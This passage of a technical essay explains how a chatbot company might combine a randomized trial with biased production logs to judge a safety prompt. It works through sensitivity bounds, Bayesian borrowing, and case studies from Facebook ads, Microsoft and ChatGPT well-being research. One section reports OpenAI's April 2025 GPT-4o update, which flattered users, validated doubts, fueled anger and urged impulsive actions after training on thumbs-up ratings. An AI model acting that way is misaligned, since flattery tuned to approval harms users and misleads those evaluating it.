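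The logs tighten only the lower limit, ruling out benefits larger than 2.3 points. The upper limit of −0.3 comes from the trial alone, so the logs add nothing to the evidence that the prompt helps. For light users, the trial doesn't establish whether the prompt helps. A B of 3 would shorten their interval from (−1.6 to +0.6) to (−0.7 to +0.6), which still includes zero. To show a benefit, the company would also need to know that the bias has some minimum size. If it had good reason to put the light-user bias between 2.5 and 3.5 points, the effect would have to be between −1.2 and −0.2.

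### Why B has to come from outside the trial

Setting B too small can be worse than setting no B. With B = 5, the combined interval for heavy users is −0.8 to −0.3, which looks very precise but excludes the true effect of −2.0. With B = 4, the logs' interval contains only harmful effects and doesn't overlap the trial's, so the company would at least notice the contradiction. A very short combined interval can therefore mean that the two sources barely agree. Only values of B between 6.2 and 7.9 would shorten the trial's interval without excluding the true effect, and larger values wouldn't shorten it.

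An analyst could use the trial to set B, but the logs would then add nothing to the trial's result. The gap between the log contrast and the trial's estimate is 6.17 points, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 7.9. If a cautious analyst set B to 7.9, the logs would allow effects down to −3.7, which is also the lower end of the trial's own interval.

More elaborate procedures have the same problem. *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data* (2021) proves that a confidence interval generally cannot adjust its length to an unknown bias and remain valid, unless the analyst has strong prior knowledge of the bias's size. Without good reason to think the bias is well below a certain threshold, an analyst can shorten the trial's interval by at most a constant factor, however large the logs are.

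### Limits on treatment and limits on outcomes

Few people have a direct intuition for the size of b, so most methods that use only logs put a bound on a source of the bias instead. These methods fall into two main families.

One family of methods limits how far a hidden trait can shift the odds of treatment. The marginal sensitivity model, proposed by Tan in 2006, sets this limit with the parameter Γ, introduced earlier to find the least confounding that a trial can detect. Here the analyst chooses the largest plausible Γ and calculates every effect consistent with it. *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (2026) extends the model to the time until an event, which would suit a company that loses track of some users before the 30 days end. It combines bounds based on outcome models with bounds based on treatment probabilities to protect against errors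 in either.

The other family limits how far the hidden trait can shift outcomes. In the outcome sensitivity model of Bonvini and colleagues, the average outcome if everyone had a given treatment differs from the logged average for that treatment by at most δ, so the effect is within 2δ of the log contrast. Lu and Ding instead use the ratio of the harm rate among people who chose the prompt to the rate among people who didn't, if both groups had the same treatment. For heavy users, this ratio is 2.03 when both groups have the prompt and 2.15 when neither does.

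A third approach combines the two kinds of limit. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2022), in *Long Story Short*, prove that the bias is at most

√E[(g − gₛ)²] × √E[(α − αₛ)²]

Here gₛ is the outcome predicted from treatment and recorded traits, and g is the prediction if the hidden trait were recorded too. The weights αₛ and α are likewise calculated without and with the hidden trait. Each weight is one over the probability of treatment for treated users, and minus one over the probability of no treatment for the rest. Recording distress would typically change a heavy user's predicted harm rate by 7.2 points and the weight by 1.04, so the bias is at most their product, 7.5 points, and would be that large only if the two changes were perfectly correlated.

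The table shows what each method would allow for heavy users if the company somehow chose the smallest limit that is true.

| What the analyst limits | True value | Effects the logs allow | Combined with the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bias itself, B | 6.17 points | −2.0 to +10.3 | −2.0 to −0.3 |
| Ratio of harm rates | 2.15 | −2.2 to +13.3 | −2.2 to −0.3 |
| Shift in each average outcome, δ | 3.47 points | −2.8 to +11.1 | −2.8 to −0.3 |
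| Product of outcome and treatment changes | 7.5 points | −3.3 to +11.7 | −3.3 to −0.3 |
| Odds of treatment, Γ | 2.67 | −4.0 to +17.0 | −3.7 to −0.3 |

Even the correct Γ leaves the trial's interval unchanged, because it allows for factors that predict harm much more strongly than distress does. Limits on outcomes work better here, but the company must know how much riskier the users who choose the prompt are to use them.

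### A trial that covers only some of the users

Bounds are more useful where a trial has no participants. Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Sensitivity Analysis Synthesizing Randomized Clinical Trials With Limited Overlap*, divide the population into the people who could have joined the trial and the people whom its entry rules excluded. If p is the excluded share, the average effect is

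(1 − p) × (effect on eligible people) + p × (effect on excluded people)

One method estimates the effect among people eligible for the trial by reweighting the trial to match those in the observational data, and bounds the effect among excluded people with a sensitivity analysis. The resulting range for the overall effect is usually narrower than one from observational data alone, and its width shrinks to zero as the share of people excluded from the trial approaches zero.

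Their guarantee of a narrower range requires "separability", meaning that the sensitivity parameter for the whole population must be a function of separate parameters for the eligible and excluded people. Lu and Ding's ratios meet this condition simply, because the analyst can set them separately for each group. Other parameters involve a further unknown quantity, so Jiang and colleagues suggest computing both ranges for them and keeping the narrower one.

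Their application compares a traditional Chinese medicine, Songling Xuemaikang, with the blood-pressure drug losartan. The trial had 602 participants, all aged 60 or under with mild hypertension. The observational data covered 3,000 patients, of whom 1,160 fell outside the trial's criteria. The researchers assumed that the hidden confounding was no stronger than the confounding from patients' initial blood pressure, which both sources recorded. The range for the difference in systolic pressure after eight weeks narrowed by 31%, from (−3.55 to +4.96) to (−2.61 to +3.31), but still included zero.

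The improvement applies to the average effect. Excluded patients make up 39% of the population and account for the whole width of the combined range, 5.92, so the range for them alone must be about 15 wide. A chatbot company would face the same limitation. If its trial excluded teenagers, who made up 10% of heavy users and had the same log contrast as adults, then with B = 6.5 the average effect on all heavy users would be between −2.0 and −0.7 before allowing for the trial's noise, but the effect on teenagers could be anything from −2.3 to +10.7.

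### When transport may fail too

All these combinations assume that the trial's result holds for similar people in the logs. *Data Fusion for Partial Identification of Causal Effects* (Lanners, Rudin and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption as well. It uses two sensitivity parameters, both proportions. The first, ρ, limits confounding. For each treatment, the average outcome that users without it would have had with it can differ by at most a share ρ from the average among users who had it. The second, γ, limits how much results can differ between the trial and the logs. For each treatment, the average outcome in the logged population can differ by at most a share γ from the average in the trial.

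For a given treatment, let e be the share of logged users who had it, M_log their average outcome, and M_trial the average in the trial. If all logged users had the treatment, their average outcome would be at most the smaller of

M_log × [e + (1 − e)(1 + ρ)] and M_trial × (1 + γ)

It would be at least the larger of the same two expressions with −ρ and −γ. Either source can therefore rule out values that the other allows. The highest possible effect is the upper limit with the measure minus the lower limit without it. Lanners and colleagues also include the trial's participants, who need no such limits, but the running example has too few of them to matter.

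For heavy users in the logs, the two parameters give the following ranges, in percentage points, leaving out sampling noise.

| | Confounding up to 30% | Confounding up to 120% |
|---|---|---|
| **Transport error up to 5%** | Impossible | −2.5 to −1.2 |
| **Transport error up to 30%** | +1.4 to +2.9 | −4.3 to +2.9 |

The trial and the logs disagree, so transport cannot be nearly perfect while confounding is nearly absent. If transport is nearly perfect and confounding is strong, the prompt helps. If transport is poor and confounding is weak, the prompt harms ordinary users. If transport is poor and confounding is strong, we cannot tell whether the prompt helps or harms them.

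So knowing about one violation gives information about the other, as *Inferring Comprehensive Cohort Causal Effects in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) also finds for a related model. With perfect transport, ρ must be at least 115% to explain the heavy-user data. If transport can be off by 10%, a ρ of 76% is enough.

Lanners and colleagues calculate the range for a grid of values and map four kinds of region. The sign of the effect is "inconclusive" where the estimated limits fall on both sides of zero, "tentative" where they fall on the same side, and "conclusive" where they still do after allowing for sampling noise. The remaining combinations are "incompatible" with the data. The edge of the region where a conclusion holds is a breakdown frontier, an idea from *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017). For heavy users, even with unlimited confounding, the finding that the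 prompt helps is conclusive up to a transport error of about 2% and tentative up to 12%.

They applied the method to third-grade test scores from the Tennessee class-size experiment. They report that the conclusion about small classes survives simultaneous violations, both on average and for the subgroups of children who started kindergarten before and after turning six. This is encouraging, but the experiment was large and had a clear result. Much smaller violations could overturn a conclusion about a safety measure that has a small effect on a rare harm.

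Proportional parameters also depend on how the analyst codes the outcome. If the company instead recorded the share of heavy users who avoided harm, 92.8% with the prompt and 90.8% without it, a transport error of just over 1% would be enough to reverse the sign. Neither 12% nor 1% is very informative unless the company also reports the scale.

### Causal-ICM: one correlation between two curves

A bound treats every bias within the limit alike. In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst also specifies a prior, a probability distribution that describes which biases are plausible before seeing the data. Dimitriou, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-ICM*, proposed a model of this kind in which one parameter controls how much the trial borrows from the observational data. Their later paper turns it into a sensitivity analysis. For each treatment, it works as follows:

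1. The analyst describes the average outcome at each value of the traits with two unknown curves, one for the trial and one for the logs. Each is a Gaussian process, a prior over curves under which similar people tend to have similar averages.
2. The analyst links the curves with a correlation r between 0 and 1. The log curve equals r times the trial curve plus √(1 − r²) times an independent curve of the same kind.
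3. The analyst updates both curves with the data. The result is the trial's own estimate plus a shift toward the logs, with a smaller variance.
4. The analyst repeats the calculation for many values of r and looks for a tipping point, where one end of the 95% interval for the effect reaches zero.

At r = 0, the curves are unrelated and the logs have no influence. At r = 1, the curves are identical, so the analysis pools the two sources completely. In between, the logs can reduce the variance only to a floor:

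variance with the logs ≥ (1 − r²) × variance from the trial alone

With r = 0.9, even infinite logs cannot reduce the standard error below 44% of the trial's, which is equivalent to running a trial about five times the size. This lower limit is 87% at r = 0.5 and 14% at r = 0.99. Dimitriou and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed trial and under mild conditions, the shift toward the logs stays bounded as the logs grow.

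The floor is a best case, and the estimate approaches it only when the trial has very little data. Suppose the company's prior for the heavy-user harm rate under each treatment has a standard deviation of 5 points. A correlation of 0.9 then implies a standard deviation of 3.2 points for b. The trial already measures the effect much more precisely than that, so even an infinite log of heavy users would reduce the standard error by only about 3%.

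In a simulation with a strong hidden confounder, Dimitriou and colleagues combined data from 50 trial participants with logs from 5,000 people. The true effect was 0.2, but complete pooling gave an estimate of about 1.0. The tipping point was a correlation of about 0.86. Above it, the interval excluded zero and the analyst would conclude that the treatment raised the outcome. With logs alone, this conclusion required a correlation above 0.96. Intervals from the combined data contained the true effect only for correlations below 0.95. An analyst who chose 0.97 would therefore have the direction right but the size wrong, and even at 0.80 the estimate was about 0.6. A tipping point shows how much an analyst must trust the logs to reach a conclusion, but not whether that trust is justified.

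Dimitriou and colleagues then studied the diabetes drug semaglutide, using synthetic data that imitate a trial of 2,922 patients and 8,907 insurance records. The drug's estimated effect on HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was −0.73 in the trial alone and −0.85 with complete pooling. The interval excluded zero for every correlation, so there was no tipping point. The estimates changed sharply between correlations of 1 and 0.99 and were almost flat below that, so the records added little unless the analyst assumed they agreed almost perfectly with the trial. This was an easy test, because the trial alone had already shown an effect. Only 213 people in the insurance data took the drug, including three in the subgroup with low initial blood sugar.

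The method would need changes before a company could use it for the prompt. Its formulas apply to continuous outcomes, but whether an episode is harmful is a yes-or-no outcome. It also uses the same correlation for every group and both treatments, although the logs may be much more reliable for some groups than for others.

### How many trial participants a log can replace

The limit that Asiaee and Pal proved for their method, B-CALM, is easier to explain to a manager, because it counts trial participants. If σ_b is the standard deviation of the prior for the bias, and σ²/n is the variance of a contrast based on n people, then n logged users are worth

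n / (1 + n × σ_b² / σ²)

trial participants. As n grows, this number levels off at σ²/σ_b². For heavy users, σ² is about 3,000 squared percentage points. With the σ_b of 2 points used earlier, the first 750 logged users already provide half of the maximum of 750 trial participants, and 7,500 provide about 90% of it.

The next table shows the result for heavy users, assuming an unlimited log, a prior centered on zero, and a trial of 4,000 heavy users whose estimate equals the true effect.

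| Standard deviation of the bias, σ_b | Most the log can be worth, in trial participants | Estimated effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 12,000 | +2.6 (+1.8 to +3.5) |
| 1 point | 3,000 | +0.6 (−0.6 to +1.9) |
| 2 points | 750 | −1.0 (−2.6 to +0.5) |
| 4 points | 190 | −1.7 (−3.4 to −0.1) |
| 6 points | 80 | −1.9 (−3.6 to −0.2) |
| No limit (trial only) | 0 | −2.0 (−3.7 to −0.3) |

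The tipping point is about 3.5 points. A company that expects a smaller bias could no longer conclude that the prompt helps, and one that expects a bias of half a point would be very confident that it does harm. Asiaee and Pal also allow a prior centered on a value other than zero. If the company had outside evidence for a bias of about +6, give or take 2, the estimate would stay close to −2.0, but the log would still add only as much information as 750 participants.

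They prove the same limit for group effects and for any comparison between groups. The logs can add more to a comparison if the analyst assumes that the groups have similar biases, but that assumption can also mislead. If the company set σ_b to 2 points for both groups and assumed a correlation of 0.9 between their biases, the standard error of the difference between heavy and light users would fall from 1.05 to 0.68 points. But the estimated effects would be about −0.4 for heavy users and −0.9 for light users, which is the wrong order.

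Asiaee and Pal confirmed the leveling-off in simulations. As the logs grew from 500 to 50,000 people, B-CALM's intervals stopped shrinking, while intervals from pooled data kept narrowing around a biased answer. In broader simulations, with 250 or 500 people in the trial and 5,000 in the logs, they used the data to help choose σ_b. B-CALM's typical error was 0.21, compared with 0.32 for the trial alone, and its 90% intervals contained the truth 94% of the time, compared with 58% for pooled intervals. Its lowest coverage, 86%, occurred when the bias was moderate and the procedure still relied too heavily on the logs. Methods that weight the trial against the logs have the same weakness.

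### Choosing the parameters and reporting them

An analyst can choose a limit by leaving out a recorded trait, repeating the analysis to see how much confounding this causes, and assuming that the hidden confounder matters no more than that trait does. Jiang and colleagues did this with initial blood pressure. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* uses a similar "hide one moderator" exercise for transport. It plots how strongly each recorded trait predicts trial membership and the size of the effect, and marks how strong a hidden trait would have to be to reverse the effect's sign.

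Such benchmarks can mislead when an unrecorded trait causes more bias than the recorded ones. If the company has equal numbers of heavy and light users, the average log contrast is +3.24 points after adjusting for hours of use and +3.93 without the adjustment. Hours of use therefore seem to cause a bias of 0.7 points, but distress causes an average bias of 4.5 points. A company that assumed distress caused no more bias than hours of use would conclude that the prompt increases harm by 2.5 to 3.9 points. The trial would reveal this mistake, because its interval for the average effect runs from −2.3 to −0.2. But the trial didn't enroll teenagers, so it couldn't reveal a similar mistake about them.

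It would be better to use outside evidence, such as a survey of users about distress and medical studies of how much distress raises the risk of harm. If the survey found distress in 67% of heavy users with the prompt and 25% of those without it, and the studies showed that distress adds at most 18 points of risk, the bias would be at most 0.42 × 18, or about 7.5 points. The combined interval would be −3.3 to −0.3, only slightly narrower than the trial's. A defensible limit may often narrow the interval this little. Earlier trials of similar measures on the same product could provide a tighter limit if the company had compared each of them with its logs.

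Dimitriou and colleagues recommend reporting the results for every correlation, from the trial alone to complete pooling, along with any tipping points. A chatbot company could do the same with σ_b, separately for each group, and give the tipping point in percentage points of harm. A clinician or regulator can question a claim like "The prompt appears to help heavy users if we expect the logs to be off by about 3.5 points or more", but not a correlation of 0.86.

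An analyst can get almost any answer by changing σ_b, as the table above shows, so a skeptic can object that the method is arbitrary. But analysts who pool the data or discard the logs also make a choice about σ_b, usually without defending it. Pooling sets σ_b to zero, and discarding the logs places no limit on it. Publishing the full range of results at least shows readers what each choice would imply. Someone still has to judge which values are plausible, which Chernozhukov and colleagues treat as an unavoidable part of the method.

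The objection is stronger when the company making the judgment sells the product. It could pick the family of limits, the benchmark trait or the outcome scale that makes its safety measure look best, then call the result robust. Fixing these choices before anyone sees the trial's results would prevent much of this, especially if people outside the company set the plausible range. If they can't agree on a range, the trial's own interval is the result to report.

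## Evidence from live products, and outcomes that appear after the trial

Other products give some idea of how large the bias in a log is likely to be. Several technology companies have assigned a change at random to some users while others chose it or were given it by an algorithm, and researchers have compared the results.

### Advertising on Facebook

The largest comparisons come from advertising. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) examined 15 campaigns that Facebook ran as randomized trials in 2015, each with between 2 million and 140 million users. Facebook withheld each campaign's ads from a control group. People in the test group saw the ads only if they visited Facebook during the campaign and the advertiser won an auction to reach them. The researchers first estimated each campaign's effect without the control group,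 as an advertiser without a trial would have to, by comparing people in the test group who saw the ads with those who did not. They then compared this estimate with the trial's result. Both estimates cover the same people in the same weeks, so a failure of transport cannot explain a gap between them.

The researchers measured lift, the extra purchases among people who saw the ads as a percentage of what those people would have bought anyway. In one retailer's campaign the true lift was 73%. The raw comparison gave 316%, matching people by age and gender gave 222%, and the best method with the richest set of traits gave 74%. This one accurate estimate did not show that the method was reliable. In another campaign the true lift was 2.4% and the closest estimate was 1,306%. In a third, where the true lift was also 2.4%, several methods gave about −10%, which would mean that the ads reduced purchases.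 In half of the campaigns, the estimated lift was off by a factor of three.

In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) repeated the exercise with 663 pairs of test and control groups, 1,673 outcomes and more than 5,000 recorded traits per user. They tried both matching people with similar probabilities of seeing the ad and double machine learning, which uses flexible models to predict who sees the ad and who responds. The table gives medians across the outcomes.

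| Outcome | Lift in the trial | Lift from matching | Lift from double machine learning | Error of double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% | 115 points |
| Middle steps, such as filling a cart | 18% | 176% | 58% | 103 points |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 64% | 24% | 57 points |

Double machine learning removed more than half of the original bias for most of the outcomes, but increased it for about a fifth of them. Where the true lift was positive, the median error was five to seven times the lift. In the running example, the bias in the logs is about three times the prompt's effect for heavy users and five to six times for light users, so the bias invented for the example is not unusually large. The version that Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer published in 2023 reports nearly the same errors.

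Gordon and colleagues think the problem lies more in the data than in the models. Facebook picks ads using information about each auction that it does not keep, so nobody can reconstruct why one person saw an ad and another did not. Netflix's estimates from logs tracked its test results far better because Netflix recorded the probabilities of its recommender's choices. A company whose classifier or reviewers decide who receives a safety measure has the same problem as Facebook if it discards the information they used, even if it stores many other user traits.

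The direction of the bias is less likely to carry over from ads to safety measures. Ad systems target people who were going to buy anyway, which usually makes ads look more effective than they are. Safety measures tend to reach people who were already at risk, which makes the measures look less effective than they are, or even harmful. The ad estimates were also more accurate when few people would have bought without the ad, because selection could then create only a small difference in purchasing. This helps little with safety measures, which exist to reach people who would often come to harm without them.

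A company with many past trials could use them to learn how estimates from its logs are usually biased. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, trained a model on 2,226 Meta ad experiments to predict a campaign's true effect from figures available without a control group, such as its budget, click rate and number of purchases after a click. These figures are biased measures of the effect, but the trials show how they relate to it. The predictions accounted for 88% of the variation in effects per dollar across held-out campaigns, compared with 19% for the industry's usual count of purchases after a click. The share fell to 37% when the model was trained on only 50 experiments. It also fell by 21 percentage points when the model had to predict campaigns from a year missing from its training data.

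Few companies will have run 50 randomized tests of safety measures, and a crisis banner and a usage limit are less alike than two ad campaigns. A company with only a few past trials could still use them to roughly check the limits it places on the bias. It could also leave out the logs and use only randomized tests. In *Synthesizing Evidence*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) reduce noise by pulling the estimate from each A/B test toward the average of many tests, which adds some bias.

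### A Windows feature that some people chose

A closer parallel to an optional safety measure comes from Microsoft. In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, Young and Dillon (2026) studied a new Windows feature whose details Microsoft keeps confidential. For two weeks in December 2022, Microsoft turned the feature on for a random sample of devices whose owners had not chosen it. In the same period, it logged other devices, 4.5% of which had the feature because their owners had turned it on. That 4.5% were used more heavily than the other logged devices.

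Young and Dillon looked at two outcomes. For one, a general measure of performance, all five methods they tried gave 95% intervals that contained the trial's result. To get this agreement, they dropped the 32% of logged devices that had too little chance of getting one treatment or the other, tuned their prediction models, and averaged 50 versions of each. With badly tuned models, even a doubly robust method did no better than the raw difference.

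No method worked for the outcome that the feature was designed to change. The estimate from the logs was that the feature lowered the probability of this outcome by 54 percentage points, compared with 43 in the trial. Young and Dillon suspect a hidden confounder, because the recorded traits barely predicted this outcome among devices with the feature. Microsoft's analysts use the same standard set of traits for many purposes, and it may miss whatever affects the outcome that a particular feature targets. A chatbot company that records users' age, region and hours of use but not their distress has the same problem. The gap may also be partly due to length of use. The feature had been available for months, so people who chose it may have been using it for much longer than the two weeks of the trial.

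Microsoft would not have detected the error with a sensitivity analysis. A hidden trait would have to explain about 75% of the remaining variation in both the treatment and the targeted outcome to reduce the estimated effect on that outcome to zero. Even a trait as influential as the strongest confounder of the general outcome would move the estimate by only about one point, but the actual error was 11 points. For the general outcome, a hidden trait that explained 1.3% of the remaining variation could have reduced the estimated effect to zero, yet that estimate was correct.

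Estimates from the logs ranked the groups in the right order. Young and Dillon divided devices by usage, manufacturer and a technical specification. In the trial, the effect on the targeted outcome ranged from −46 points in the most responsive group to −23 in the least responsive. The log estimates for the same groups were −56 and −41, so the bias was about 10 points in the first group and 19 in the second. Correcting both estimates for the average bias of 11 points would give −45 and −30, which is nearly right for the first group but overstates the effect on the second by about a third.

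### When logs rank the groups correctly

A correct ranking can be useful even if every estimate is wrong, for example when a company can offer a measure to only some of its users. Peysakhovich and Lada (2016), in *Combining observational and experimental data to find heterogeneous treatment effects*, used Facebook's logs to predict which people would respond most to recommendations of new pages to follow. For each of 120 million users, they used 60 days of data to measure how closely daily time on Facebook tracked the number of posts from pages the user already followed. They then trained a model to predict from recorded traits which users would be in the top fifth.

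The predictions were checked against an A/B test in which about 400,000 of 8 million eligible users saw a new kind of recommendation. The recommendations increased time on Facebook more among people with higher predicted responses (p < 0.01). The estimates for each band of users had wide margins of error, so the evidence supports a broad upward trend rather than a precise ranking. Lada, Peysakhovich and colleagues later developed the approach with simulations and a large recommendation problem in *Observational Data for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Application to Recommender Systems* (2019).

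The method depends on how the bias changes with the effect. The log contrast is the sum of the effect and the bias, so it ranks two groups correctly unless the bias falls by more than the effect rises from one group to the other. Peysakhovich and Lada argue that a correct ranking is plausible for recommendations, because keen users respond more and also have more reasons to be active on days with many posts, which makes both the effect and the bias larger for them.

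For the prompt, the effect rises by 1.5 percentage points between heavy and light users, while the bias falls by 3.4 points. The ranking reverses because distress increases both the benefit of the prompt and the distortion in the logs. Other safety measures that people at risk seek out may have the same problem. Microsoft's success with ranking is therefore weak evidence that a safety log will rank groups correctly.

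Peysakhovich and Lada recommend adding the log's prediction to the trial's model as one more trait, much as Jung and Yang do. But the trial needs enough participants to determine whether that prediction should have a positive or a negative weight. The company's trial of 8,000 people would detect the difference between heavy and light users only about 30% of the time. Models of group effects can also add more noise than information. *Do contemporary causal inference models capture real world heterogeneity* reports that, even in data sets with at least one useful estimate of group effects, 80% of the estimates had a higher mean squared error than a model with the same effect for everybody.

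### What AI companies have measured

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab have collected both randomized and observational evidence about ChatGPT. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial in which 981 people used different versions of the chatbot, including voice and text, with different instructions about how to use it. The trial measured loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence and problematic use. A parallel study used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million ordinary conversations for emotional cues, and surveyed more than 4,000 users.

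A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues in the ordinary conversations. In both studies, very heavy use was associated with signs of dependence. In the trial, people who used voice had better well-being after adjustment for time spent, while those who used the chatbot longer or started out lonelier had worse.

The trial did not randomize how long people used the chatbot, so the link between heavy use and dependence could be confounded even within the trial. People who are becoming dependent for other reasons may spend more time on it. The result for voice, when adjusted for usage time, is also less reliable than a plain comparison of the arms. Voice may change how long people talk, and adjusting for something the treatment affects can bring back the bias that randomization removed.

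Phang and colleagues presented the two studies side by side without combining them statistically. To estimate a bias function, they would have needed the same treatment and outcome in both sources, but the ordinary conversations lacked the trial's measures of well-being. They did run the same classifiers on the trial's 31,857 conversations, and the results could supply a shared outcome, although emotional language in a conversation is an imperfect guide to how the person is doing.

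Meta has published a long series of A/B tests on its chatbots, with engagement as the main outcome. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each test lasted seven days and typically gave 10% of traffic to each arm. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and 19.4% in depth (how much they used them, among people who used them at all). Meta handled safety separately, with classifiers, human review and adversarial testing before each release.

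A test like this could also measure harm, but the company would have to count everyone it randomized, including those who leave. The depth measure leaves out people who did not use the characters during the test, and the new model may affect who those people are. If a safety measure drove distressed users away, the harm rate among the remaining users would fall even if the safety measure helped nobody.

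None of these product studies uses a bias function to combine a randomized test of an AI safety measure with production logs. The successful tests of these methods used medical, educational and simulated data.

### The sycophancy update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which randomized tests gave misleading results. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

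Before the release, OpenAI had run A/B tests on a small number of users. The tests tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of responses, and patterns of use, and people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and went ahead because of the favorable results, a decision it later called wrong.

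People probably did prefer the new model, and the randomized tests measured that preference without confounding, but they did not measure whether the model's agreement was good for people. Adding millions of logged ratings would only have made the estimate of that preference more precise. The update made this problem worse by adding a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the company was training the model to do well on one of the measures it then used to judge the model. An independent measure of harm, such as a questionnaire or a clinical record, would be harder to satisfy in this way.

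### Harm that appears after the trial ends

Some harms take longer to develop than an A/B test lasts. Dependence on a chatbot, for example, might take months to affect someone's life. A company could run its trial for a year, but it would have to wait that long to act. Its logs may already contain a year of outcomes, though these are confounded. Several methods combine a short trial with such logs by assuming some link between short-run and long-run confounding.

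Suppose the company wants to know how the prompt affects harm among heavy users in the year after the 30-day trial. By day 30, the prompt has relieved a quarter of the distressed users, and both the trial and the logs record who is still distressed.

| | With the prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| In distress at day 30, trial | 30% | 40% |
| In distress at day 30, logs | 50% | 25% |
| Harmed in the following year, if in distress at day 30 | 30% | 36% |
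| Harmed in the following year, if not | 5% | 5% |

The true effect on harm over the year is 12.5% − 17.4% = −4.9 percentage points. The log contrast is 17.5% − 12.75% ≈ +4.8 percentage points.

The simplest way to link the short-run and long-run biases is to assume they are equal. The company would then subtract the 30-day bias of 6.17 points from the yearly contrast and get −1.4. This understates the benefit because the yearly bias is larger, about 9.7 points.

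A second method, the surrogate index, uses the logs to predict the yearly outcome from the short-run one and applies the predictions to both arms of the trial. *What Should an Experiment Measure?* (Kawato, 2026) explains that the method assumes that once we know someone's short-run outcome and recorded traits, knowing whether they were treated would not help predict their long-run outcome. The logs do not have to show who was treated. In the example, the logged harm rate is 32.8% for people in distress at day 30 and 5% for the others, so reducing the share of people in distress by 10 percentage points gives an estimated effect of −2.8 percentage points. The method misses the prompt's further benefit to people who are still in distress.

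Kawato also describes a correction by Athey, Chetty and Imbens that allows for such further benefits. It takes the long-run harm rates from the logs, separately for each treatment, and weights them by the short-run results of the trial. If S is the short-run outcome, the average long-run outcome under treatment t is

Σₛ E[Y | T = t, S = s, logs] × P(S = s | T = t, trial)

With the prompt this is 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 5% = 12.5%, and without it 0.4 × 36% + 0.6 × 5% = 17.4%, which gives the true effect of −4.9 percentage points. The gain in precision can be large, because distress is much more common than harm and a trial can measure it more easily. With 2,000 heavy users per arm and very large logs, the standard error would be 0.43 points, compared with 1.13 points from following the participants for a year. Using the logs would therefore improve precision as much as making the trial seven times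 as large.

This precision depends on latent unconfoundedness, the assumption that among logged users with the same recorded traits and the same short-run outcome under a given treatment, the choice of treatment is unrelated to the long-run outcome. The assumption would fail if people whom the prompt had relieved by day 30 were still more fragile than people who had never been in distress. If the relieved people's yearly risk were 15% instead of 5%, the true effect would be −3.9, but the correction would give −2.6. Relieved people make up a larger share of the users who chose the prompt than of the trial's participants, so the logs would exaggerate the risk of calm users with the prompt. Yearly logs also describe the chatbot as it was a year or more ago, which makes transport less reliable.

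### What a short trial should measure

Real logs are unlikely to record distress directly. Suppose they contain only a classifier's flag, which marks 80% of people in distress at day 30 and 10% of everyone else. If the company used the flag in place of distress in the correction, it would estimate an effect of +0.1, and a prompt that prevents nearly five harmful episodes per hundred heavy users would look useless. Some confounding would remain because users with the same flag status still differ in distress.

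Kawato shows how a trial can solve this problem by measuring both the flag and distress. The trial then reveals how often the flag goes up at each level of distress. Among 1,000 logged heavy users, 162 have the prompt and a flag, and 198 have the prompt and no flag. Let p₁ be the probability of choosing the prompt among people who would be in distress at day 30 with it, and p₀ the probability among the others. Then

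162 = 1,000 × (0.3 × 0.8 × p₁ + 0.7 × 0.1 × p₀)

198 = 1,000 × (0.3 × 0.2 × p₁ + 0.7 × 0.9 × p₀)

The solution is p₁ = 60% and p₀ = 26%. A second pair of equations, with the number of people harmed on the left-hand side, gives the harm rates of 30% and 5%, which are missing from the logs. Repeating this for users without the prompt recovers the true effect of −4.9.

From this reasoning Kawato derives three rules for the trial:

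1. Collect the same coarse measurement that the logs contain, in the same way.
2. Measure the underlying characteristic in enough detail to remove the confounding. Once this detail is known, the coarse measurement should carry no further information about who chose the treatment or about the average long-run outcome.
3. Distinguish no more levels of the characteristic than the coarse measurement can separate. A yes-or-no flag supports only two levels of distress, because three would leave more unknowns than equations.

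The flag also has to be reasonably accurate. If it went up almost as often for calm users as for distressed ones, the two equations would be nearly identical, and small errors in the counts would cause large errors in the answer.

The second rule can fail if the flag predicts later harm even among people with the same level of distress, perhaps because it picks up talk of a specific plan. Kawato therefore derives bounds that remain valid in that case. The company can work out how likely each kind of person was to choose each treatment, and could weight their outcomes by one over that probability. But only the trial records distress and only the logs record the yearly outcome, so the company does not know which weight belongs to which outcome. The highest possible average comes from pairing the largest weights with the worst outcomes, and the lowest from pairing them with the best. The upper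 bound on the effect is the highest average with the measure minus the lowest without it, and the lower bound is the lowest average with the measure minus the highest without it.

For the prompt, the bounds run from −9.8 to +8.4 points before allowing for noise. The company could also assume that, among people with the same treatment and flag, those in distress are at least as likely to come to harm as the others. The bounds would then narrow to between −9.8 and +0.1 points, which would almost establish that the prompt helps but leave the size of the benefit very uncertain.

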